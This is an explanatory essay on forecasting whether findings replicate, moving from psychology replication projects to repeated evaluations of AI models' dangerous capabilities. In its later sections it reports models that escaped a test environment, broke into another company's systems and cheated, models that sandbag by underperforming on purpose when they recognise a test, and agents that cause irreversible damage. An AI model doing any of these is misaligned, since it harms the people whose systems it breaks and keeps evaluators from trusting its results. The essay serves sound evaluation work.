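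Pawel and Held also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a significant repeat, 0 otherwise). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores .25. In psychology the flat prior scored .394 and the best method .289, so ignoring the original studies and forecasting 50% every time would have been more accurate. In philosophy the best method scored .148.

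Shrinkage may have fallen short partly because Pawel and Held's "sceptical" prior is only mildly sceptical. It is centred on zero, but its spread is set to whatever fits the original result best. Without heterogeneity, the method multiplies the original estimate by 1 − 1/z². For the invented trial this gives 15 points instead of 20, with a .87 chance that a repeat is positive and a .36 chance that it is significant again. Since a significant result has a z score of at least 1.96, the formula shrinks it by at most 26%, whereas the average effect in the psychology replications fell by half.

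A more sceptical prior could shrink estimates further. No separate correction for selection would be needed if the prior described all the effects that researchers test and each effect got one trial with one planned analysis. The mix of true effects among trials with an observed effect of 20 points would then be the same whether or not journals published the less impressive trials. But if a team tries several trials or analyses and reports the best, 20 points is the highest of several results, and the forecast has to allow for how many there were.

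### A larger project in 2026

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate findings from a much wider range of research. They started with a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They made 1,500 of these available for replication, and teams completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Teams chose what to replicate based on expertise and cost, so the final sample was not fully random.

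Each team registered its design in advance, after reviewers had examined it. Some teams collected new data and others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed. The median repeat had 545 participants or other units, compared with 206 in the original. It had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

In the replications, 49.3% of the findings were significant again with the same pattern with each paper weighted equally, and 55.1% with each claim weighted equally. The median correlation fell from .25 to .10, an even larger proportional drop than in the 2015 project. Tyner and colleagues had selected only positive results, so they expected some decline.

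In another 9.7% of papers, the repeat was significant but showed the opposite pattern. For any significant original result, p-rep puts the chance of a reversal, significant or not, at 8.3% or less. The difference is within the margin of error, and an opposite pattern may not always mean a simple change of sign. But for many of these studies, p-rep should have put the chance of a reversal far below 8.3%, and non-significant reversals would add to the 9.7%. So p-rep seems to have been too optimistic, even though it counts any result in the same direction as a replication.

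Thirteen criteria for replication gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and repeat data, which counts the original result towards its own replication. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reports simulations in which, at typical sample sizes, these criteria could not reliably determine whether a finding had replicated. One original study and one repeat often contain too little information to tell. Combined estimates that corrected for possible bias in the originals were much closer to the repeats' results than to the originals'.

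### Which information helped to predict replication

The original p-value is of some help in predicting replication. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the teams' experience and expertise did. In psychology, Pawel and Held's better forecasts gave a result that replicated a higher probability than one that didn't about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the social science project, the statistical forecasts did little better than guessing.

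Effect size also helps rank findings, since larger original effects tended to be followed by larger effects in replication. The correlation between the two was .51 in the 2015 psychology project and .43 in the 2026 project. But a forecast that the replication would match the original effect size would usually have been too high.

Replication rates also varied by field in the 2015 project, where about a quarter of the social psychology findings were significant again, compared with half of those in cognitive psychology. A low replication rate can come from low-powered studies or from testing mostly false ideas, so these rates don't show how many of the effects were real. In the aggregate formula given earlier, a 36% replication rate fits a field where half of the tested effects are real and studies have 40% power, but it also fits one where only 1 in 22 is real and power is 80%.

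In either case, fewer than a quarter of all studies would get significant results. Yet more than 90% of published psychology studies report positive findings, according to *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*. So if either field is realistic, journals must be publishing very few of the negative results, or researchers must be turning negative results into positive ones through their choice of analysis. A reader who knows how a result was selected can therefore make a much better forecast than one who has only the p-value.

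Surprising findings seem to replicate less often, as expected if they start with a lower prior. *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes a journal issue devoted to repeating "important" results in social psychology, including some that challenged established theories. The replications failed to confirm the original result in 10 of 13 studies. In *A Bayesian bird's eye view of ‘Replications of important results’*, Marsman, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2017) found that only 3 of 44 effects had a 95% interval that excluded zero in the expected direction. But the issue's editors had deliberately looked for findings with uncertain support, so surprise may not explain the failures.

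The social science project in Pawel and Held's data shows the opposite pattern. Its original studies came from *Nature* and *Science*, which are known for promoting novel results, and 13 of 21 were significant again when replicated. That rate is higher than the psychology project's, though differences in design and sample size could explain it.

Lindsay and other editors at *Psychological Science* later treated a surprising finding, low power and a p-value only slightly below .05 as three warning signs, according to *Binge eating among older women*. The invented trial has a p-value of .046, and its power would be only about 52% even if the true uplift were 20 points, so it would have all three signs if its result were unexpected.

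Human judgement may add information that statistical methods lack. In the social science project, the prediction market gave every finding that replicated a higher probability than any finding that didn't. Its Brier score was .114, compared with .272 for the best statistical method. Traders could consider whether a claim was plausible, while the statistical methods used only effect estimates and sample sizes. This gives some support to using informative priors, but the project covered only 21 studies, and in economics the market did slightly worse than the shrinkage methods.

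Automated forecasts have had mixed results so far. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner, 2026) describes a public competition in which teams trained models on past replications and then predicted new ones. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat the .25 Brier score that someone with no information could get by giving every claim a 50% chance. All fifteen teams beat it in the second round, but only eight of fifteen did in the third. In the third round, 61% of the claims the models rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 29% of those rated least likely. The models could tell the two groups apart, but the top-rated claims replicated much less often than predicted.

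## What carries over to repeated tests of an AI model

Replication teams in psychology recruited new people, often years after the original study, so the true effect could change. When testers rerun an unchanged AI model under the same conditions, its true success rate on a task stays the same, and batches of attempts differ only by chance. Forecasts of these repeats should therefore be more reliable than forecasts of psychology replications were. However, testers can rarely use p-rep to make them, because it applies to differences, and many alarming results about AI models aren't differences.

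### Existence, rate and comparison

People who report that a model broke into a network may mean that it can do so at all, that it does so in a certain share of attempts, or that it does so more often than an older model or an unaided person. These claims need different evidence.

One verified success shows that a model can do a task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats such a success as conclusive, and as a lower bound on the model's capability, since the model might do better elsewhere. Later failures don't change this. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a previously unknown flaw that the model found in a widely used open-source database system, and an exploit that let it run its own code on the server. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest. Whether the exploit works doesn't depend on whether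 the model could find the flaw again.

The strength of a dangerous-capability result depends on how well it was verified. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) says that a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that a model has an ability by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the same testing would produce a false finding from a model without the ability. If ε is 5%, the factor is 20, which raises a prior of 1% to 17%. If ε is 0.1%, the factor is 1,000, which raises the same prior to 91%.

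The formula assumes that testing always finds an ability that exists. But Kaur also argues that failing to find an ability is almost no evidence that the model lacks it, because testing usually misses rare abilities. Both can't be true of the same test. If testing finds an existing ability only one time in 20, the factor of 1,000 falls to 50 and the 91% falls to 34%. This correction matters less for an exploit that anyone can run, because ε is then close to zero.

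Estimating a rate takes repeated attempts. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) is about AI agents that do irreversible damage while carrying out ordinary tasks. On one task, the most capable model in the study did damage in 5 of 32 runs and completed the work properly in the other 27. Those five runs show that the damage can happen, but the results are consistent with a rate anywhere from 5% to 33%. If the rate is 5 in 32, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

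Only a comparison has the form that p-rep assumes, in which the effect can fall on either side of zero. A success rate can't be negative, so "the same sign" means nothing when the claim is about existence or rate. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, with 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, do allow a comparison. The difference is 30 points, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.21, or 21 points.

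That gives a z score of 1.41 and a p-rep of .84. The bell curve is a rough fit for ten attempts, partly because it leaves out ties. An exact calculation can instead treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each checkpoint. Over another ten attempts each, it gives a .76 chance that the newer checkpoint would score higher again, a .09 chance of a tie and a .15 chance that the older one would score higher. Both calculations start from flat priors, which have the faults already described.

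*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference between models only when their intervals don't overlap. The two checkpoints' 95% intervals, 11% to 61% and 31% to 83%, overlap widely, so they don't meet this standard. For two equally precise estimates, the rule requires a z score of at least 2.77 for the difference, which is also Held's threshold for the intrinsic credibility of an unexpected finding.

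### Forecasting the next ten attempts

Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts at a task. The simplest forecast is to treat 10% as the true rate, which makes the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. This forecast ignores the large uncertainty in a rate estimated from only ten attempts.

A uniform prior, which makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, takes that uncertainty into account. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt fails is (n − s + 1) / (n + 2). With one success in ten, this is 10/12. If the next attempt does fail, the chance that the one after it fails rises to 11/13, then 12/14, and so on up to 19/21 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions cancels most of the terms:

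(10 × 11) / (20 × 21) = .26

The chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is therefore .74.

The chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts depends heavily on the prior, as the next table shows. The prior in the 5% row is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 18 failures in a row, and the prior in the 1% row to a uniform prior updated on 98.

| Success rate expected beforehand | Before any attempts | After 0 of 10 | After 1 of 10 | After 3 of 10 |
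|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (uniform prior) | .91 | .48 | .74 | .94 |
| 5% | .34 | .26 | .45 | .71 |
| 1% | .09 | .08 | .16 | .30 |

Someone with a uniform prior expects at least one success in ten attempts with probability .91. After they see one success in ten, their probability of at least one success in another ten falls to .74. The result is mildly reassuring to them, so a uniform prior poorly describes someone who is alarmed by a single success.

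Someone surprised by a success can still arrive at a forecast of .74. A sceptic might be 99% sure that the model can't do the task at all, but have no idea how often it would succeed if it could. This is a mixed prior, like the ones used for precognition. A verified success rules out "can't do it at all" and leaves only the uniform part of the prior, so the sceptic's forecast jumps from .01 to .74. A different sceptic, who thought the model could probably do the task but only about once in a hundred attempts, would end up at .16. The data from ten attempts can't show which sceptic had the better prior.

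The second sceptic's prior works badly when a model succeeds every time. After GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts, it implies only a 12% chance of success on a thirteenth, because it includes 98 imaginary failures. The uniform prior implies a 93% chance, which seems much more sensible, and a 52% chance that the next 12 attempts would all succeed.

### Many attempts at few tasks

These forecasts apply to one task. Ten attempts at The Last Ones sample the model's behaviour ten times but test it on only one of the networks it might attack, so they provide little evidence of how it would do on another network, and more attempts at the same task don't help with that.

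Suppose that a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks in some area and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. An evaluator picks ten tasks at random and runs each one ten times. If the evaluator treats the hundred attempts as independent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. But the average also depends on how many easy tasks the evaluator happened to pick. Success rates differ between tasks with a variance of 0.16, and attempts at a single task vary with a variance of 0.09. The correct standard error is

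√(0.16 / 10 + 0.09 / 100) = 0.13, or 13 points.

Running each task a hundred times instead of ten would reduce the standard error only to 12.7 points, while running a hundred different tasks once each would reduce it to 5 points.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* proposes one remedy, a clustered standard error, which accounts for the similarity of results within a group. *evalci* cites the paper as finding that a clustered error can be more than three times as large as the standard error evaluators usually report.

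In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates and checked how often various 95% intervals contained the true rate. Clustered intervals missed it too often in small samples. The usual bell-curve interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. At 12 successes out of 12, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older method designed for proportions, or an interval from the uniform prior, which runs from 75% to almost 100% for 12 out of 12.

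For more complicated tests, many statisticians now favour hierarchical models, which estimate every task's success rate and the spread between tasks together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian version developed at AISI for evaluations that may have 20 or fewer data points. It uses partial pooling, a form of shrinkage that moves each task's estimate towards the average for all tasks. Suppose the average success rate is 25% and, given the spread between tasks, this average counts as much as four attempts, one of them successful. A task the model solved three times out of three then gets an estimate of (1 + 3) / (4 + 3), or 57%, instead of 100%. A task it failed three times out of three gets 14% instead of zero.

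Luettgau and colleagues also object to safety thresholds that rely on a single score. If the threshold for concern were a 25% success rate, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% would fall on opposite sides of it despite being nearly the same. A posterior distribution gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. With a uniform prior, that probability is 71% for the older checkpoint, which had 3 successes in 10.

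*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a simpler hierarchical model for repeated tests of one fixed system and extends it to prompts by treating each wording as a separate task. This shows how much a result depends on wording, which helps forecast whether it will repeat when a team writes its own prompts.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* uses a hierarchical model to separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. The language models in its example averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. They answered repeated questions more consistently on the tables, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another. A rerun of the same table questions should therefore match the original closely, while a new set of table questions might not.

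Hierarchical models appear to give steadier estimates when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with three simpler methods. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. The paper's models are part of the HiBayES package, so this isn't an independent test of that package.

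No method can estimate the spread between tasks from a single task. AISI left its cyber ranges out of its estimates of the length of task that models can complete, because it had only two in the spring of 2026. It instead used a larger set of shorter tasks and calculated the uncertainty by resampling both tasks and runs. Even that set had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

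A small set of tasks adds less error to a comparison between two models if both attempt the same tasks. In the example with ten tasks, the difference between two models tested on separate sets would have a standard error of about 18 points. If both models attempted the same ten tasks, and one model's advantage was the same on each, the difficulty of the tasks would cancel out and the standard error would be about 4 points. The difficulty cancels only partly when the advantage varies from task to task.

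### Declaring a capability absent

A success can prove that an ability exists, but failures can only show that it is rare. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, use a one-sided test for absence. The evaluator chooses a success rate p₀ high enough to matter, runs n independent attempts and counts the successes. The evaluator then calculates the probability that a model with a true rate of p₀ would succeed that many times or fewer. If that probability is 5% or less, the evaluator can conclude that the true rate is below p₀.

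The probability of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p₀)ⁿ, and solving for n gives the number of attempts needed. The last column of the next table uses the same test with one success.

| Rate to rule out | Attempts needed with no successes | Attempts needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Kaur also gives 299 for a 1% rate. Ten failures in a row rule out only rates above 26%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability had too little data to support the policy claims that came with them.

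They also propose a sequential version, which updates the evidence after each attempt and stops once it is strong enough. It needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average if the ability is absent. This saving can't apply to the 299 attempts, because a model with a 1% success rate fails 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time, so any rule that declared the ability absent sooner would be wrong too often. The saving must come in larger designs that allow an occasional success.

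Testing for several abilities requires more attempts at each. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, keeps the chance of wrongly clearing even one of 20 abilities below 5% by testing each at 0.25%. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 597 failures instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also work out Simes's correction, which is less strict and compares the tests' p-values in order of size.

Tests that find no harm also provide evidence. Suppose a model produces a certain kind of harmful output for either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. By Kaur's calculation, 520 prompts without any harm make the higher rate about 14 times less likely relative to the lower one. The same number of harmless results provides weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless results can't halve its odds relative to a rate half as large. Kaur suggests that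 evaluators of very rare harms should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

### Errors that every rerun repeats

These calculations hold only if the test measures what it should. If a rerun shares a flaw with the original, more attempts will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

On AISI's hardest range, for example, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The 93% forecast for a thirteenth success therefore applies to a network with the same error. The model might well have got in without the head start, but more runs with the error in place couldn't show that. AISI would have to correct the setup and start again.

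Faulty graders cause a similar problem. Suppose a model never succeeds at a task, but the grader wrongly passes 5% of its failures. A thousand attempts will produce about 50 apparent successes and a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 6%, which seems to prove that the model has the ability. Another thousand attempts will probably give a similar result. If the evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can correct the estimate. For example, if the grader passes 5% of failures and 90% of real successes, an apparent success rate of 12% becomes (12 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 8%.

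AI models now do much of this grading. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating intervals directly from an AI judge's scores, which it describes as common practice, and offers software that corrects for the judge's mistakes. For a dangerous capability, it is probably better to have a person check every apparent success, since there are usually few.

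*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) examines whether replication would expose defects that its researchers already knew about. One defect was a scoring rule that counted any answer the software couldn't read as "A", so the model got credit for it whenever "A" was correct. The first of the paper's two studies covered 16 combinations of a model and a defect. In six of them, a replication would have reproduced the distorted result. In four it would not have, and the rest were inconclusive or impossible to evaluate. The study's design made the size of the distortion predictable in five of the six, which weakens them as evidence, and the tests did not involve dangerous capabilities. Still, replication can't be relied on to catch this kind of mistake.

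Models can also find the answers during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped from their test environment and broken into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, they obtained information there that helped them cheat. Their scores were therefore an unreliable measure of their success rate, as they would be in any rerun that left the same route open. But the breakout was itself a verified hacking success, so it proved that the models were able to hack.

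### When a repeat fails

A second team that sees no successes hasn't necessarily contradicted the first. After 1 success in 10, the uniform prior gives a .26 chance that the next ten attempts will all fail, even if nothing has changed. After 12 successes in 12, that chance is less than one in a million, so ten failures would almost certainly mean that the model or the test had changed.

Results often differ between tests because the elicitation differs. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks to compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A second team with a smaller token budget could have run that sixth task many times and wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do it reliably.

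A failure counts for more when the testers would probably have succeeded with a model that had the ability. Suppose a skilled team gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failure by that team divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 9. If a fixed set of prompts produced harm once per thousand prompts in dangerous models and half as often in safe ones, Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 failures to provide the same evidence. A team that fails to repeat an alarming result should therefore show that its methods can elicit a similar ability from a model known to have it, as a laboratory does when it runs a positive control.

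Models sometimes underperform on purpose when they recognize a test. This is called sandbagging, and every rerun may also repeat the error it causes. The AI Security Institute has a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a capability, and the argument includes evidence that the testers guarded against both sandbagging and ordinary weak elicitation. According to the template's commentary, confidence in such an argument should fall as a model's results approach the danger threshold.

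It seems rare for a second team to rerun a developer's own alarming test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* attributes this to limited disclosure. Developers typically publish scores, summaries or selected examples, but not enough material for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. The paper describes the April 2026 release of Mythos Preview as unusually open. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside groups tested the model, but important parts of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

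AISI was one of those outside groups, but it used its own tests, so its evaluation was closer to a conceptual replication. Much of the evidence for a jump in hacking ability held up on these tests. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On The Last Ones, it completed 22 steps on average, six more than the next best model.

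The model failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial part, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A few weeks later, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. That doesn't prove the older checkpoint could have done it with better elicitation, but the original failure would have been a poor basis for reassurance about the model's next version.

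### One alarm among many tests

A company that tests a new model for many dangerous abilities will sometimes get an alarming result by chance. Suppose it runs 20 independent tests against an older model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the new model is no more dangerous on any of them. The chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = .64.

This assumes that the whole 5% false-positive rate is for differences in the dangerous direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, half of the false positives would make the new model look safer, and the chance of a false alarm would be .40. In practice, a model's scores on different tests also tend to rise and fall together, which makes a false alarm somewhat less likely but several at once more likely.

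If the company publishes only its most alarming result, p-rep will greatly overstate the chance that a repeat would have the same sign. When there are no real differences, the largest of 20 z scores averages about 1.87, which corresponds to a p-rep of .91, but the true chance is .50.

Bonferroni's correction would require each of the 20 tests to reach the 0.25% level before it counted as an alarm, which raises the z score needed from 1.64 to 2.81. The company would then miss more real effects, which could be dangerous. It could instead keep the 5% level and rerun any test that raised an alarm, using entirely new attempts. A false alarm would recur in 5% of reruns, so each test would have the same 0.25% chance of raising a false alarm twice. The company would learn of possible dangers earlier and would still have less than a 5% chance of confirming any false alarm across the 20 tests, provided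 the rerun didn't share a flaw with the original.

Selection has much less effect on the claim that a model can do something at all. A working exploit still works however many times the model failed beforehand. But the estimated success rate depends heavily on the number of failures. With a uniform prior, one success in ten attempts gives a .74 chance of at least one more in the next ten, while one success in a thousand gives a .02 chance. Someone who sees only the record of the successful attempt can't tell which forecast to use.

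## When results from earlier models count as prior evidence

Failures by earlier models are also part of the record. Suppose a new model succeeds once in ten attempts at a task that earlier models had failed 90 times. With a uniform prior, the ten new attempts alone give a .74 chance of at least one success in the next ten. If the 90 failures count in full, the record becomes one success in a hundred, and the chance that the next ten attempts all fail is

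(100 × 101) / (110 × 111) = .83.

The chance of another success is then only .17. But the failures came from other models, so someone has to judge how relevant they are to this one.

### Shuffling the labels

Results are **exchangeable** if shuffling the labels that show where each came from would not change any forecast. A forecaster can then treat them as draws from a single population, so each result is evidence about the others.

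Ten attempts by an unchanged model at one task pass this test, because nobody would change their forecast on learning that the success came on the eighth attempt rather than the third. Exchangeable attempts needn't be independent, since an early success is a reason to expect more successes.

Even a small update can make it important to know which version of a model produced each result. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the older one on both of AISI's earlier ranges, so a forecast of the older checkpoint's next ten attempts should distinguish its results from the newer one's. The importance of the version also depends on what is being forecast. GPT-6 Astra and its update, GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, so the version hardly matters for forecasting success. It matters a great deal for forecasting cost, because Constantin reports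 a median of $429 per success for the first model and $168 for the second.

The labels matter most when the models come from different generations. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through that network. On tests by the security company Irregular, its average success rate on full attack scenarios was 27%, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Later models are usually better, so shuffling the labels would throw away useful information. The models' deviations from the trend may be exchangeable, however.

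### Counting old results at a discount

A **power prior** is a compromise between counting old results in full and ignoring them. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For successes and failures, this means multiplying the old counts by that power. With a power of 0.1, the 90 failures count as nine, and the chance of another success in ten attempts is .56.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best weight. For a success rate, it can be written as

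1/E = 1/N + 2D

where N is the number of old attempts and E is the number of attempts they are worth. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the old model's true success rate differs from the new one's. If the rates are equal, D is zero and the old attempts count in full. If they differ at all, E can't exceed 1/(2D), however many old attempts there are.

| Old model's true rate | New model's true rate | Worth of 90 old attempts | Worth of a million old attempts |
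|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 58 | 160 |
| 1% | 10% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The formula is an approximation that works best when E is large, so the last row is only rough. It still shows why a long history of failures shouldn't outweigh a short test of a much better model. But the weight depends on the new model's true rate, which the test was supposed to measure. Reznik shows that doubling the best weight reduces accuracy only slightly, so a rough guess based on past updates may be good enough for an ordinary update, though it could be far too high after a jump.

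Another option is to treat the weight as unknown and let the new data inform it, which statisticians call a normalized power prior. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen (2023) proved that with enough data the weight goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't go to one if they match. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) made a similar point in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*. Reznik defends the fall to zero, arguing that a tiny weight on a huge dataset can still leave a useful amount of information.

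Ten attempts give almost no information about how much weight the old failures should get. One success in ten has a probability of .26 if the old failures count at one tenth, .09 if they count in full and .09 if they don't count at all. The data therefore favour one tenth by only about three to one over either alternative, and they can't distinguish full weight from none. Someone who started by treating all weights as equally likely would put the probability of another success at .37.

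*From priors to performance* compares power priors with robust mixture priors, which combine a prior based on the old data with a vague one. The new data then shift the weight between those two components. The next table gives the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts. It includes a simple mixture prior that starts with a 90% chance that the old failures count in full and a 10% chance that they don't count at all.

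| Successes in the first ten | Failures count in full | One tenth | Mixture | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .17 | .56 | .23 | .74 |
| 2 | .25 | .72 | .60 | .88 |
| 3 | .32 | .82 | .91 | .94 |

Mythos Preview succeeded three times in its first test on The Last Ones. Three successes lower the chance that the old failures are relevant from 90% to 6%, while one success leaves it at 90%. The mixture therefore adjusts well to a clear jump, but it doesn't help resolve the disagreement over a single success, where the choice of weight matters most.

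### Ninety failures by one model or nine

The 90 failures might have come from one AI model or from nine models with ten attempts each. A hierarchical statistical model can account for this by treating each AI model's success rate as a draw from a distribution of rates across models. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of methods for clinical trials, describes a related approach in which each earlier source has its own weight and each weight depends on the others.

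Choosing a discount means deciding how much models differ. Suppose true scores vary between models with standard deviation τ, and the old model's score has standard error σ. As an estimate of the new model's true score, the old score has variance σ² + 2τ², because both models' true scores vary around the average. Its weight is therefore σ² / (σ² + 2τ²), or one third if τ equals σ. *ANPP* (2024) describes a more general correspondence between power priors and hierarchical models.

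The structure of the hierarchical model can matter more than the weight. Suppose each AI model either has an ability or lacks it entirely, and ten failures are enough to show that a model lacks it. With a uniform prior on the share of models that have the ability, if the first nine models lack it, the tenth has a 1 in 11 chance of having it. If only one earlier model was tested and it lacks the ability, the next has a 1 in 3 chance. But once the tenth model succeeds, we know it has the ability, and the other nine provide no evidence about how often a model with the ability succeeds. The forecast is therefore .74 again, the same as if they had never been tested.

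On this view, the earlier failures make the success surprising but don't make a repeat less likely. Counting them in full gives .17 because it assumes all ten models share one success rate. The failures still matter if the success might be a grading error, because they lower the prior probability of a real success. Checking the success by hand would therefore do more to settle the forecast than arguing about how much weight to give the failures.

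Hierarchical models also tend to underestimate sudden jumps, because they use past results to estimate the spread between AI models. Suppose earlier AI models averaged 10% on a test, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, and a new one scores 40% with a standard error of 10 points. The shrinkage formula gives the new score a weight of 4 / (4 + 100), or about 4%, and the estimate falls to 11%. The jump is probably real, but the formula attributes almost all of it to chance because no earlier model had made one like it.

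### Priors that follow the trend

When models are improving, a prior centred on old scores is too low. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks this improvement with the **time horizon**, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

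*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)). Suppose last year's best model had a time horizon of 2.5 hours, a new model scores 25 hours, and the measurement has a standard error of one doubling. That error is realistic, because METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table compares three priors, each a bell curve with a spread of one doubling. In the last column, a repeat means testing the same model on a fresh set of tasks.

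| Centre of the prior | Chance of a score of 25 hours or more | Estimate after the test | Chance that a repeat exceeds 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's score | .01 | 8 hours | .20 |
| Doubling every 7 months | .13 | 14 hours | .45 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | .50 | 25 hours | .70 |

The same score has a one-in-a-hundred chance if we expect no change from last year, and an even chance if we expect the current trend to continue. A sceptic who shrinks it towards last year's score is assuming a year without progress, which isn't cautious.

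The middle row uses the older trend, which METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025. Forecasters who relied on it had trouble this year. In January, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and the forecast already seemed much too conservative. The forecast looks better now that METR has reported 27 hours, although the new tasks make the two figures hard to compare.

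AISI had a similar experience with hacking tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months the following February, and newer models then beat its projections. The pace may still be changing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays another METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. A trend prior should therefore include uncertainty about the slope, which makes the prior wider for predictions further ahead.

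The slope seems more reliable than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, but it would matter a lot to a safety team with a threshold of, say, 16 hours.

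Nguyen and Fithian found another problem when they reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Departures from the trend among early models may be a poor guide to departures among current ones.

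A trend in one area may not apply to another, either. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. It didn't find the same acceleration on a fourth, although it had limited data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures for real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's trend would be a risky prior for how much a model helps novices in a laboratory.

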